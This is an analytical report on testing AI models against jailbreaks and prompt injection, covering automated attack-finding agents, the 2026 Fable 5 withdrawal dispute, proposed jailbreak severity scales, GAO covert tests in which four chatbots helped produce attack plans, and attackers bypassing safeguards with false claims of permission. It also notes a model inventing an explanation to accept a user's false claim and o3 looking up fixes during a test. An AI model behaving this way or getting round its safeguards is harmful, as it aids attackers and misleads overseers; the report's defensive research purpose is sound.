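The comparison with HarmBench exaggerates the improvement, because the HarmBench row appears to contain only plain requests, without the benchmark's 18 attack methods. Random selection, at 53.1%, is a better baseline. Choosing prompts that worked on several small models added almost 29 percentage points to that, and the same prompts worked on larger and newer models. But the most effective set was the worst for comparing models, because a prompt that breaks nearly every model doesn't show how they differ.

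The refreshed prompts are also a static test, because they are not adapted to the defense being tested. They succeeded only 7% of the time against a version of Llama 3 protected by Circuit Breakers, but Nasr and colleagues nearly always broke that defense with adapted attacks.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, February 2026) uses AI agents to reproduce attacks described in research papers. One agent plans how to reproduce the attack, a second writes the code and a third checks the code against the plan. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. Manual work can take weeks or months after a paper appears.

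On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but the typical difference was 5.7 points in either direction, and individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. For five attacks, giving the agents the original code as well as the paper raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. A test suite built from papers alone could therefore make models look safer than they are.

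Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models. The open model GPT-OSS-120B had an average attack success rate of only 9.1%, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time. Without that attack, the average would have been 6.6% and the tests would have missed the model's worst weakness.

Frequent test updates make it harder to compare results over time. Suppose a developer's old model fails 20% of last year's test and its new model fails 30% of this year's. The new model may be less safe, or the test may be harder. To find out, a tester would have to run both models on both versions of the test, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the old model. Fang and colleagues list, as future work, versioned releases that would allow such comparisons.

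Updating a test may change models' rankings less than their scores. When Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues generated a second test that shared no prompts with the first, only 4 of the 45 pairs among ten models changed order (a rank correlation of 0.822). Both tests used the same attack algorithms, however, so a test with a new class of attack might change the order more.

Both projects also depend on published attacks, whereas AutoDojo can write new prompt injections for each target. Attackers may use a method for months before anyone writes about it, and reducing the work on a paper to 28 minutes doesn't shorten that delay. A truly new class may also take longer than 28 minutes. Fang and colleagues say that attacks that don't fit their shared software still need manual engineering, and that they haven't yet covered attacks that use images. Their system could also help attackers, since it turns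 a published description into a working program.

### AI systems that look for new attacks

Automated discovery could shorten the slowest step for developers, but attackers can use it too. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues wrote in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (December 2024) that earlier automated attack methods had been either varied or effective, but rarely both. Later methods are much stronger.

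OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker against its browser agent. The attacker found what OpenAI calls a new class of prompt injection, along with strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. OpenAI responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. The exposure window was zero if no outsider had used the attack by then, but OpenAI can't be certain of that.

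Its successor is GPT-Red. OpenAI trained it by having it attack models that were learning to resist it, according to the company's *GPT‑Red* (2026). In a test on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 competition, people had done better than the search program, but the competition and the GPT-5.1 test used different targets and budgets.

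An early version of GPT-Red found another class of attack, which OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought". These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI then trained later models against such attacks, and the success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol was less than 10%. Damianakis and Psounis might well group this class with long-context examples instead of calling it new.

Other evidence suggests that AI systems mostly find new attacks by recombining old ones. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new algorithms for optimising suffixes. The best one succeeded on 80% of 40 harmful requests against an open safeguard model from OpenAI, compared with 48% for the best of 33 existing methods. The agents mainly combined and adjusted parts of those methods, and rarely came up with new ideas. They did much worse when they started with only one existing method, even with internet access.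 This fits the argument that future attacks will reuse known parts, but the researchers suspect that their setup also limited the agents' originality.

Automated discovery is more useful to a developer if it explains why an attack works. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had AI agents state a hypothesis about a weakness, and what evidence would disprove it, before running a test. The agents found 117 weaknesses in eight families. Attacks based on them succeeded on 47.0% of new tasks, versus 32.8% for the best rival search method, although previously published attacks did slightly better on one of the three benchmarks. Fixing the conditions that made the weaknesses possible cut the success rate on one benchmark by 41 percentage points.

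Developers have some advantages over outside attackers. OpenAI can let its own attacker read the target's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and it can spend far more on computing than most of them. It can also search for attacks before release, when outsiders can't yet misuse the model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that others can't use it.

But attackers don't need GPT-Red, because the agents in *Claudini* and *Agent Hacks Agents* ran on commercially available models, and *Claudini*'s code and the attacks it found are public. Automation can also make a minor discovery dangerous. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers' software turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards, but an attacker with similar software could start from any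 weak jailbreak posted online.

After release, an attacker can use a new jailbreak as soon as automated discovery software finds it. The developer still has to build a fix, check it for false positives and deploy it, which could take days in Anthropic's case. Automated discovery therefore probably helps developers most before release, and attackers most when a developer is slow to deploy fixes or has published the model's weights.

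## What did the Fable 5 dispute show about judging a jailbreak after release?

When someone reports a jailbreak in a released model, the developer needs time to build a fix. Meanwhile, somebody has to decide whether the jailbreak is serious enough to withdraw the model. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 justified withdrawing the model, and they had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was.

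### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On the same day, it gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable 5's safeguards mattered a great deal. The company doubled the staff working on them in the month before the release.

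Outside testers had mixed results. Bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Bansal in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*. But UK AISI had a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange within hours, and adapted it to longer agent tasks within days, according to Anthropic's model card, as cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anthropic had told the US government about the planned release several times, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

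Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

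On June 12, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. Soon after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it needed government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

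Talks in Washington had stalled by June 16. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer can promise. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that in the same month, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, part of Lutnick's department, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. A day later, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that only the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) still had to approve Fable 5's return. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

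By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include that claim. The figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so another technique could still obtain the same information.

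### Two accounts of June 12

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave its account of the dispute in a post on X, which Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic gave its own account in public statements and through sources who spoke to journalists.

| Point in dispute | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance to respond | Officials asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused | Officials called at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat |
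| Seriousness | The bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities | The bypass was simple, worked on other models and revealed no flaw in the safety systems |
| Acting against one company | No other model passed the bar that Mythos had set | The same standard would halt new releases across the industry |

The two accounts are partly compatible. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and those talks could have come before the 1 p.m. call. The accounts mainly conflict on how much officials told the company, and on whether it refused to fix the bypass or refused only to take the model down before seeing the evidence. CNAS quotes Anthropic as saying the evidence was only "verbal".

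The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. The administration had threatened export controls over foreign access a couple of weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic had also been fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. If foreign access was the deciding concern, a better way to rate jailbreaks would not have prevented the order.

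Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and considered the government's response far out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions software defenders normally ask. The Decoder reports that she called this "Defense Oriented Prompting", not a jailbreak. It was a jailbreak by the definition used here, because Anthropic had set Fable 5's safeguards to block some routine security work as part of the safety margin. Her objection is a stronger argument that the jailbreak was not severe, since one that unlocks only routine work does little harm.

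Others criticised the government's use of an export control. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody argued that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

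Defenders of the order pointed to Anthropic's conduct. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or paused access. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael still believed that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

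### What weaker models could already do

Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities.

This is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that the technique couldn't produce more dangerous ones. To find out, a tester would have to try it on vulnerabilities that only a model like Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't describe such a test.

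The administration seems to have been more concerned with the model behind the safeguards. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It unlocked more tasks than Amazon's jailbreak did, but the US government did not restrict GPT-5.5. A complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards, however, would have given the public something close to Mythos, so even a small breach could reasonably worry an official who thought larger ones might follow. The government had to consider what the next jailbreak might release, as well as the effects of the one Anthropic was assessing.

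### The proposed severity scale

A severity score measures how much harm a discovered jailbreak makes possible, regardless of how it works. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

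Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What assessors ask | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or types of attack does it work for? | One vulnerability | Many targets or tasks |
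| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could therefore produce work that impresses a security expert but still be too hard for most people to reproduce.

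If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level. They may raise that level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples at each end of the scale. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

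Adding the scores can produce an odd ranking. Suppose that each axis runs from 0 to 4, and assessors score two invented jailbreaks:

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public trick that gives beginners slight help with many tasks | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| A secret technique that finds one unknown flaw in software used worldwide | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

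The public trick gets more than twice as many points, although a hostile government might pay far more for the secret technique. Anthropic's draft allows for this by letting assessors raise a jailbreak's level when its output is severe enough on its own, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise the level when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other known ones. Some of the most dangerous jailbreaks may therefore get a high rating only through the assessors' judgement.

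### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic asks readers to imagine a jailbroken model finding it, either in that month or today. The table applies the draft's rules to a technique that lets a model find only this flaw.

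| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Other tools that can find it | None, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | High | 0 |
| Breadth | 0, because it is a single vulnerability | Not scored |
| Ease and discoverability | Depend on the technique | Not scored |
| Level | Above CJS-0, and assessors could raise it because the software is so widespread | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both cases, but the level falls because attackers no longer need the model. The floor therefore applies only within a single assessment, since a later one can start from new scores and end lower.

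*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes an earlier scale, from the AI security group 0DIN, that instead rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how much prohibited content the model produces. A scale based only on content gives the same answer the same score in any year, which makes scores easier to compare over time. But it can also rate a fact from a textbook as highly as a new discovery.

Anthropic's approach is more useful for deciding whether to withdraw one model than for judging how much danger the public faces. If ten companies released models that could find serious flaws on request, jailbreaking an eleventh to do the same would be rated CJS-0, even though attackers would be far better equipped than before. None of these scores would reflect Jassy's concern about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models.

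### The CNAS alternative

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed judging jailbreaks on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three overlap with Anthropic's axes.

| What is being judged | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak provides | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Number of tasks it works for | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one field or across several |
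| Availability to attackers | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponisation | Partly under diffusion |
| Length of task it can sustain | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer is less dangerous than one that keeps an agent working on an attack for hours, though both could have the same breadth. CNAS also covers every kind of misuse, while Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity. But CNAS gives no points or levels, so two agencies could agree on all four axes and still disagree about overall severity.

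CNAS focuses more on procedure. It wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. They would then rate the severity, share information within government and decide what to make public. They would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

If that procedure had been followed in June, the comparison with weaker models would have come before the export order. Instead, Anthropic published the comparison on the day the government lifted the controls.

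### Scoring an attack that nobody had listed

Both proposals use fixed criteria to rate what a jailbreak provides, how widely it works and who can use it. Assessors can apply these criteria to any mechanism without having to say which attack class it belongs to. If someone had used verse to get hacking help in 2025, assessors could have rated the jailbreak without deciding whether verse was a new class or a form of rewording. A fixed list of attacks can't accommodate new mechanisms in this way, because testers can only include attacks they know about.

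However, a severity scale can score a jailbreak only after somebody finds and reports it. It doesn't identify future classes, estimate how many exist or stop any of them. It can shorten the exposure window only by helping people decide sooner how to respond.

A new mechanism is also harder to score than a familiar one. Assessors need experiments to measure breadth and ease of weaponisation, and on the first day they may have only one example. If a technique has worked on the only task anyone has tried, its breadth is unknown, but a hurried assessor might record it as low. Government testers showed how wrong such a score could be when their software turned a weak jailbreak of an Anthropic model into a universal one. Assessors could reduce this risk by publishing the number of tasks they tried alongside the score and reassessing the technique as evidence comes in.

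Anthropic's draft takes account of novelty in one way, by letting assessors raise the level if a jailbreak exploits a basic capability and will take a long time to fix. A new class is more likely than a variant to need a new kind of defence, which Anthropic expects to take weeks or months. Novelty alone does no harm, so it is sensible that a new class would get no increase if existing defences can stop it.

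### Who scores, and against what?

The choice of baseline strongly affects the result. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would probably have a capability gain of zero and therefore be CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it was. An assessor who compared the technique only with conventional security tools might find a real gain. One who thought the technique could eventually reach Mythos-level capabilities would probably give it a high score. The rule against lowering a level does not prevent a lenient assessor from assigning a zero at the start.

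The baseline also changes quickly, and at different rates for different tasks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that models anyone can download are now extremely useful for organising various parts of a cyberattack. But the evaluation it cites found that one of them, Kimi 2.5, was competitive on structured security tasks and weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. An assessor who used the structured-task result as the baseline for a jailbreak that finds vulnerabilities would underestimate the capability gain.

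Every likely scorer has some conflict of interest:

- **Anthropic** judged that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 were minor. It was valued at $965 billion and preparing to list its shares, so it had a strong reason to want its model back on sale.
- **Amazon** had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its report put that investment at risk, which makes it hard to dismiss as self-interested, but Amazon is also helping to write the scale.
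- **The NSA** had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic would have had reason to doubt its neutrality.
- **CAISI** belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the export order. Even so, by Anthropic's account, its researchers praised the safeguards.

The Resilient Cyber article favours an independent owner for the scale and considers the security organisation OWASP the most natural home. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, called AIVSS. Its founding members include the article's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA. Moving the scale there wouldn't remove the conflicts, but one company or agency would find it harder to set the baseline alone.

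Software security shows the risk of relying on a single number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a precedent, has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. For years, US federal agencies used its basic scores to set repair deadlines. Those scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced the deadline rules with a decision procedure that considers such circumstances.

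A jailbreak that works on a shop's chatbot is much more dangerous when it works on an agent that controls a company's servers. Anthropic's draft has no axis for what the jailbroken system can reach, so both cases would get the same score.

In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft in its published version, and no government appears to have adopted it. The scale also doesn't settle the question that divided the two sides in June. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak. CNAS lists possible responses, from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access, and recommends stronger ones for higher risks. Neither Anthropic nor CNAS says how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should withdraw a model.

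## What can a government agency conclude from a passed test?

Governments use test results as overseers, to judge models that companies want to release to the public, and as customers, to decide whether to use a model in their own work. An overseer can't control who will use a public model, and the attacker will often be the user. A customer chooses the users, data and tools, so it can limit the harm when an attack succeeds.

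### Testing before public release

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for the government to test AI models before release. Developers could give the government access to certain "covered frontier models" for 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, which the NSA will administer (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that companies can decline to take part. But developers might doubt how free that choice is, because the administration forced Fable 5 offline ten days after Trump signed the order.

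A classified benchmark is a fixed test. Secrecy makes it hard for developers to train against the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking which attack classes it contains. If the benchmark measures what a model can do in cybersecurity, a high score indicates how much harm a jailbreak could unlock, not how hard one is to find. To measure that difficulty, the government would have to use the 30 days to attack the safeguards. That should be enough time for a useful attempt, since UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 in hours.

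CAISI already does some open-ended testing. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for risks involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the new framework to draw on that work. In one such collaboration, testing with NIST, CAISI's parent agency, uncovered two novel vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. According to CyberScoop, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to bypass OpenAI's protections and remotely control computer systems that OpenAI's agent could reach.

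According to The Decoder, about 40 researchers in an earlier NIST exercise, held in October 2024, spent two days attacking several AI systems and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. NIST never published the results, reportedly for political reasons. Many of the 139 may have been variants, but without publication, other testers could not classify them or add them to their own tests.

UK AISI combines fixed evaluations with red-teaming and recommends regular reassessment, but it isn't a regulator and can't block a release. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, developers should use open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour,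 as well as standard evaluations. Their safeguards should withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, and they should update their safety reports after release.

### Testing for an agency's own use

The number of AI uses at 11 federal agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

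The main rules for these uses come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, where the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment under conditions that reflect its real use, and must keep monitoring it afterwards. If the supplier won't reveal the model's workings, the agency can query the model and study its answers. Under a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, agencies should include testing and monitoring in their contracts. Neither memorandum lists jailbreaks to try.

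These safeguards depend on the agency classifying the system correctly. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets employees use two chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and some clinicians use them for patient records. In June 2026, the VA's inspector general found that the department had classified neither as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). The department gave clinicians general training but did not centrally evaluate their prompts or the chatbots' answers (VA OIG, 2026). Even an excellent test of the underlying models would not have shown whether clinicians were using the chatbots safely.

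Agencies rely on FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services. Its assessors check security controls such as encryption, access and incident response, and providers must keep reporting on their security after authorisation. These requirements matter for an AI service that stores confidential records, but they don't show how its model responds to a jailbreak.

NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations covers how to design, run and report benchmarks, but not open-ended red-teaming. Separate NIST work shows why testers should also review what a model did to get its score. When OpenAI's o3 model had to fix faulty software, it sometimes looked up the fix in a newer version online. A safeguard test can mislead in a similar way. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted encoded requests only because it usually couldn't understand them.

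The table compares what these rules and programmes involve.

| Rule or programme | Binding? | Fixed test | Open-ended testing | Retesting after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2 | No | Classified benchmarks | Possible during the 30 days | Framework concerns the period before release |
| CAISI agreements | No | Yes | Yes | By agreement |
| UK AISI | No | Yes | Yes | Recommended |
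| EU AI Act and code | The Act is, the code is not | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of updating safety reports |
| OMB memoranda | Yes, for agencies | Agency chooses | Agency chooses | Monitoring of high-impact uses |
| FedRAMP | Yes, for most cloud services that hold federal data | List of security controls | Attacks on the cloud service | Yes |
| NIST benchmark draft | No | Yes | Outside its scope | No schedule |

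Even rules that call for adversarial testing may not specify the method. Cisco (2026) makes this criticism of NIST's risk management framework and of the EU AI Act's article on high-risk systems, whose requirements don't apply yet. Cisco sells AI security products and so benefits from demand for more testing, but the gap it describes is real. Two agencies could both report adversarial testing even if one had replayed 100 old prompts and the other had paid experts to attack the system for a month.

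### Four chatbots under covert test

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO made the results public on November 18 in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). With help from experts, it had chosen two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each.

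Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the chatbot's last answer. They planned to stop once a chatbot gave them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

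All four chatbots gave GAO's investigators such information in less than 12 hours. Each chatbot's safeguards refused requests, removed material or suspended an account, but GAO got around them with what it calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". To check the plans, investigators did further research, visited locations and consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander.

If Brinsa's account is right, all four chatbots passed a small fixed test and then failed an adaptive one run by the same people. Nothing in the published findings suggests that GAO needed a new class of attack. As in the agent-hijacking experiments, known methods worked once somebody adapted them to the target.

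OpenAI's response shows how a success rate can hide this kind of failure. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT answers from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9% per answer. That rate would look good on most benchmarks, but an attacker can assemble a usable plan from many answers that look acceptable separately, so a test of this risk has to judge the whole conversation.

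GAO tested each chatbot only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) points out. All four attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent and each had a 47% chance of success, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result suggests that the average chance was higher than 47%. For any one chatbot, a single successful attempt shows only that its safeguards can fail. GAO didn't reveal which company's product gave which result, so nobody can use the tests to rank the chatbots.

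The tests are also an outdated guide to current products. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the whole audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026. All four companies say they have improved their safeguards since the tests, but GAO's published results don't show whether the same methods would still work.

GAO found that the plans were viable, but the attacks might still have failed. Investigators could not safely check every step, and they built no weapons. GAO also says the information wasn't new, although the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Applying Anthropic's severity scale, which so far covers only cybersecurity, to a jailbreak like this would mean asking how much the saved time helps an attacker who could find the same facts elsewhere.

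### How real attackers got past safeguards

GAO's investigators were imitating attackers, but in August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, published a study of real ones. AI coding tools often save users' prompts, and Talos had collected many of these records from people using AI for cybercrime or to hunt for software vulnerabilities.

Talos found that users most often claimed to have permission, and it found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks. Some users said they owned the equipment they were targeting, and others described the work as a security competition or a search for bugs. The models often accepted these claims without proof. Other users split a suspicious project into harmless-looking parts or described it in neutral language.

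One model objected to a bulk email campaign because the recipients had never signed up for the service. When the user claimed that the recipients were old customers, the model accepted this and invented an explanation for evidence that contradicted it. Another model repeatedly refused to continue work on a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had written the basic version.

Talos doesn't give a success rate, so its study can't show how often such claims fail. The sample is also biased toward careless attackers, who had exposed their records by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Some of them were highly skilled, but more careful attackers may use more careful methods. The study's main lesson is that attackers have little reason to invent a new class of jailbreak while a simple claim works.

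This is a good reason to keep fixed tests as a minimum requirement. A tester could easily attach 20 unsupported claims of permission to each of 100 forbidden requests and see whether the model complies. The GAO tests suggest that the minimum should also include whole conversations, since prompts from published lists may already be too easy for leading models.

In a hypothetical group of 100 models, simple methods can jailbreak 40. A fixed test catches 30 of those and wrongly fails none of the others. Seventy models pass, including ten that are vulnerable. About 14% of the models that passed are therefore vulnerable, compared with 40% of the original group, so a pass is useful evidence that a model resists simple methods.

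Now suppose the government wants to know which models a skilled team could jailbreak in a month. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, so the answer may be all 100. If so, that includes the 70 that passed, and the government has learned nothing about that risk from the test. The government can reasonably delay a model because it failed a fixed test, but to judge the threat from skilled attackers, it also needs to know how long experts tried to break the safeguards and what they achieved.

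### An assistant that reads letters

Suppose a benefits agency receives 200,000 letters a year and holds two million case files. It wants an AI assistant to read each letter, open the relevant file and draft a reply. Because outsiders write the letters, the agency worries most about prompt injection. A letter could contain instructions that make the assistant open another person's file and put private details from it in the reply.

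The supplier tested the assistant with 20 known injection techniques, each in 30 sample letters. None of the 600 attempts succeeded. The table shows what the agency can conclude.

| Conclusion | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|
| The assistant resists these techniques in letters like the samples | Yes |
| Fewer than 0.5% of similar attempts would succeed | Only if the 600 attempts were independent |
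| Fewer than about 14% of attackers' techniques would work | Only if the 20 are a random sample of those techniques |
| It resists somebody who studies it and adapts | No |
| It resists a class that was not in the test | No |
| It will resist the same attacks after a model update | No |

The second row applies the reasoning behind the rule of three to 600 attempts, and the third applies it to 20 techniques. The third row's figure is probably more realistic, because attempts that share a technique are not independent. Even that figure may be too low, since the supplier chose techniques that were already known and may have trained the assistant to resist them.

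Suppose 20 of the year's letters contain an attack. If each has a 0.5% chance of success, the agency can expect one breach every ten years. But if the attackers have a method that works 81% of the time, as CAISI's best adapted attack did in its agent-hijacking evaluation, the agency can expect about 16 breaches a year. The supplier's perfect score is compatible with both outcomes, so the agency has to plan for the possibility that the test missed an effective attack.

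### Limiting what a missed attack can do

The agency can start by limiting the assistant's permissions. An assistant that can open any file puts all two million at risk. Instead, ordinary software could read the case number on each letter and let the assistant open only that file. An attacker could still write somebody else's case number on the letter, so the software should send replies only to the address already on file, and a staff member should approve any change of address or bank details.

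With these limits, an injection can still spoil a draft reply, but it can't make the assistant collect other people's files or send them to a stranger. The limits work regardless of the attack's wording or class, for the same reason CaMeL's do. They also have to cover every route out of the system. If the assistant could search the web, it might leak information through its search terms.

The agency can use logs to discover what the permissions didn't prevent. The software should record each letter, the file it opened, the model's version and every attempted action. A request for a second file would trigger an alert, even if the software refused it. When researchers describe a new class of injection, staff can also search old letters for it and contact anyone affected. The logs will contain personal information, so the agency needs rules for who may read them and when to delete them. GAO's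 *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) indicates that the agency can't assume federal guidance covers all of this.

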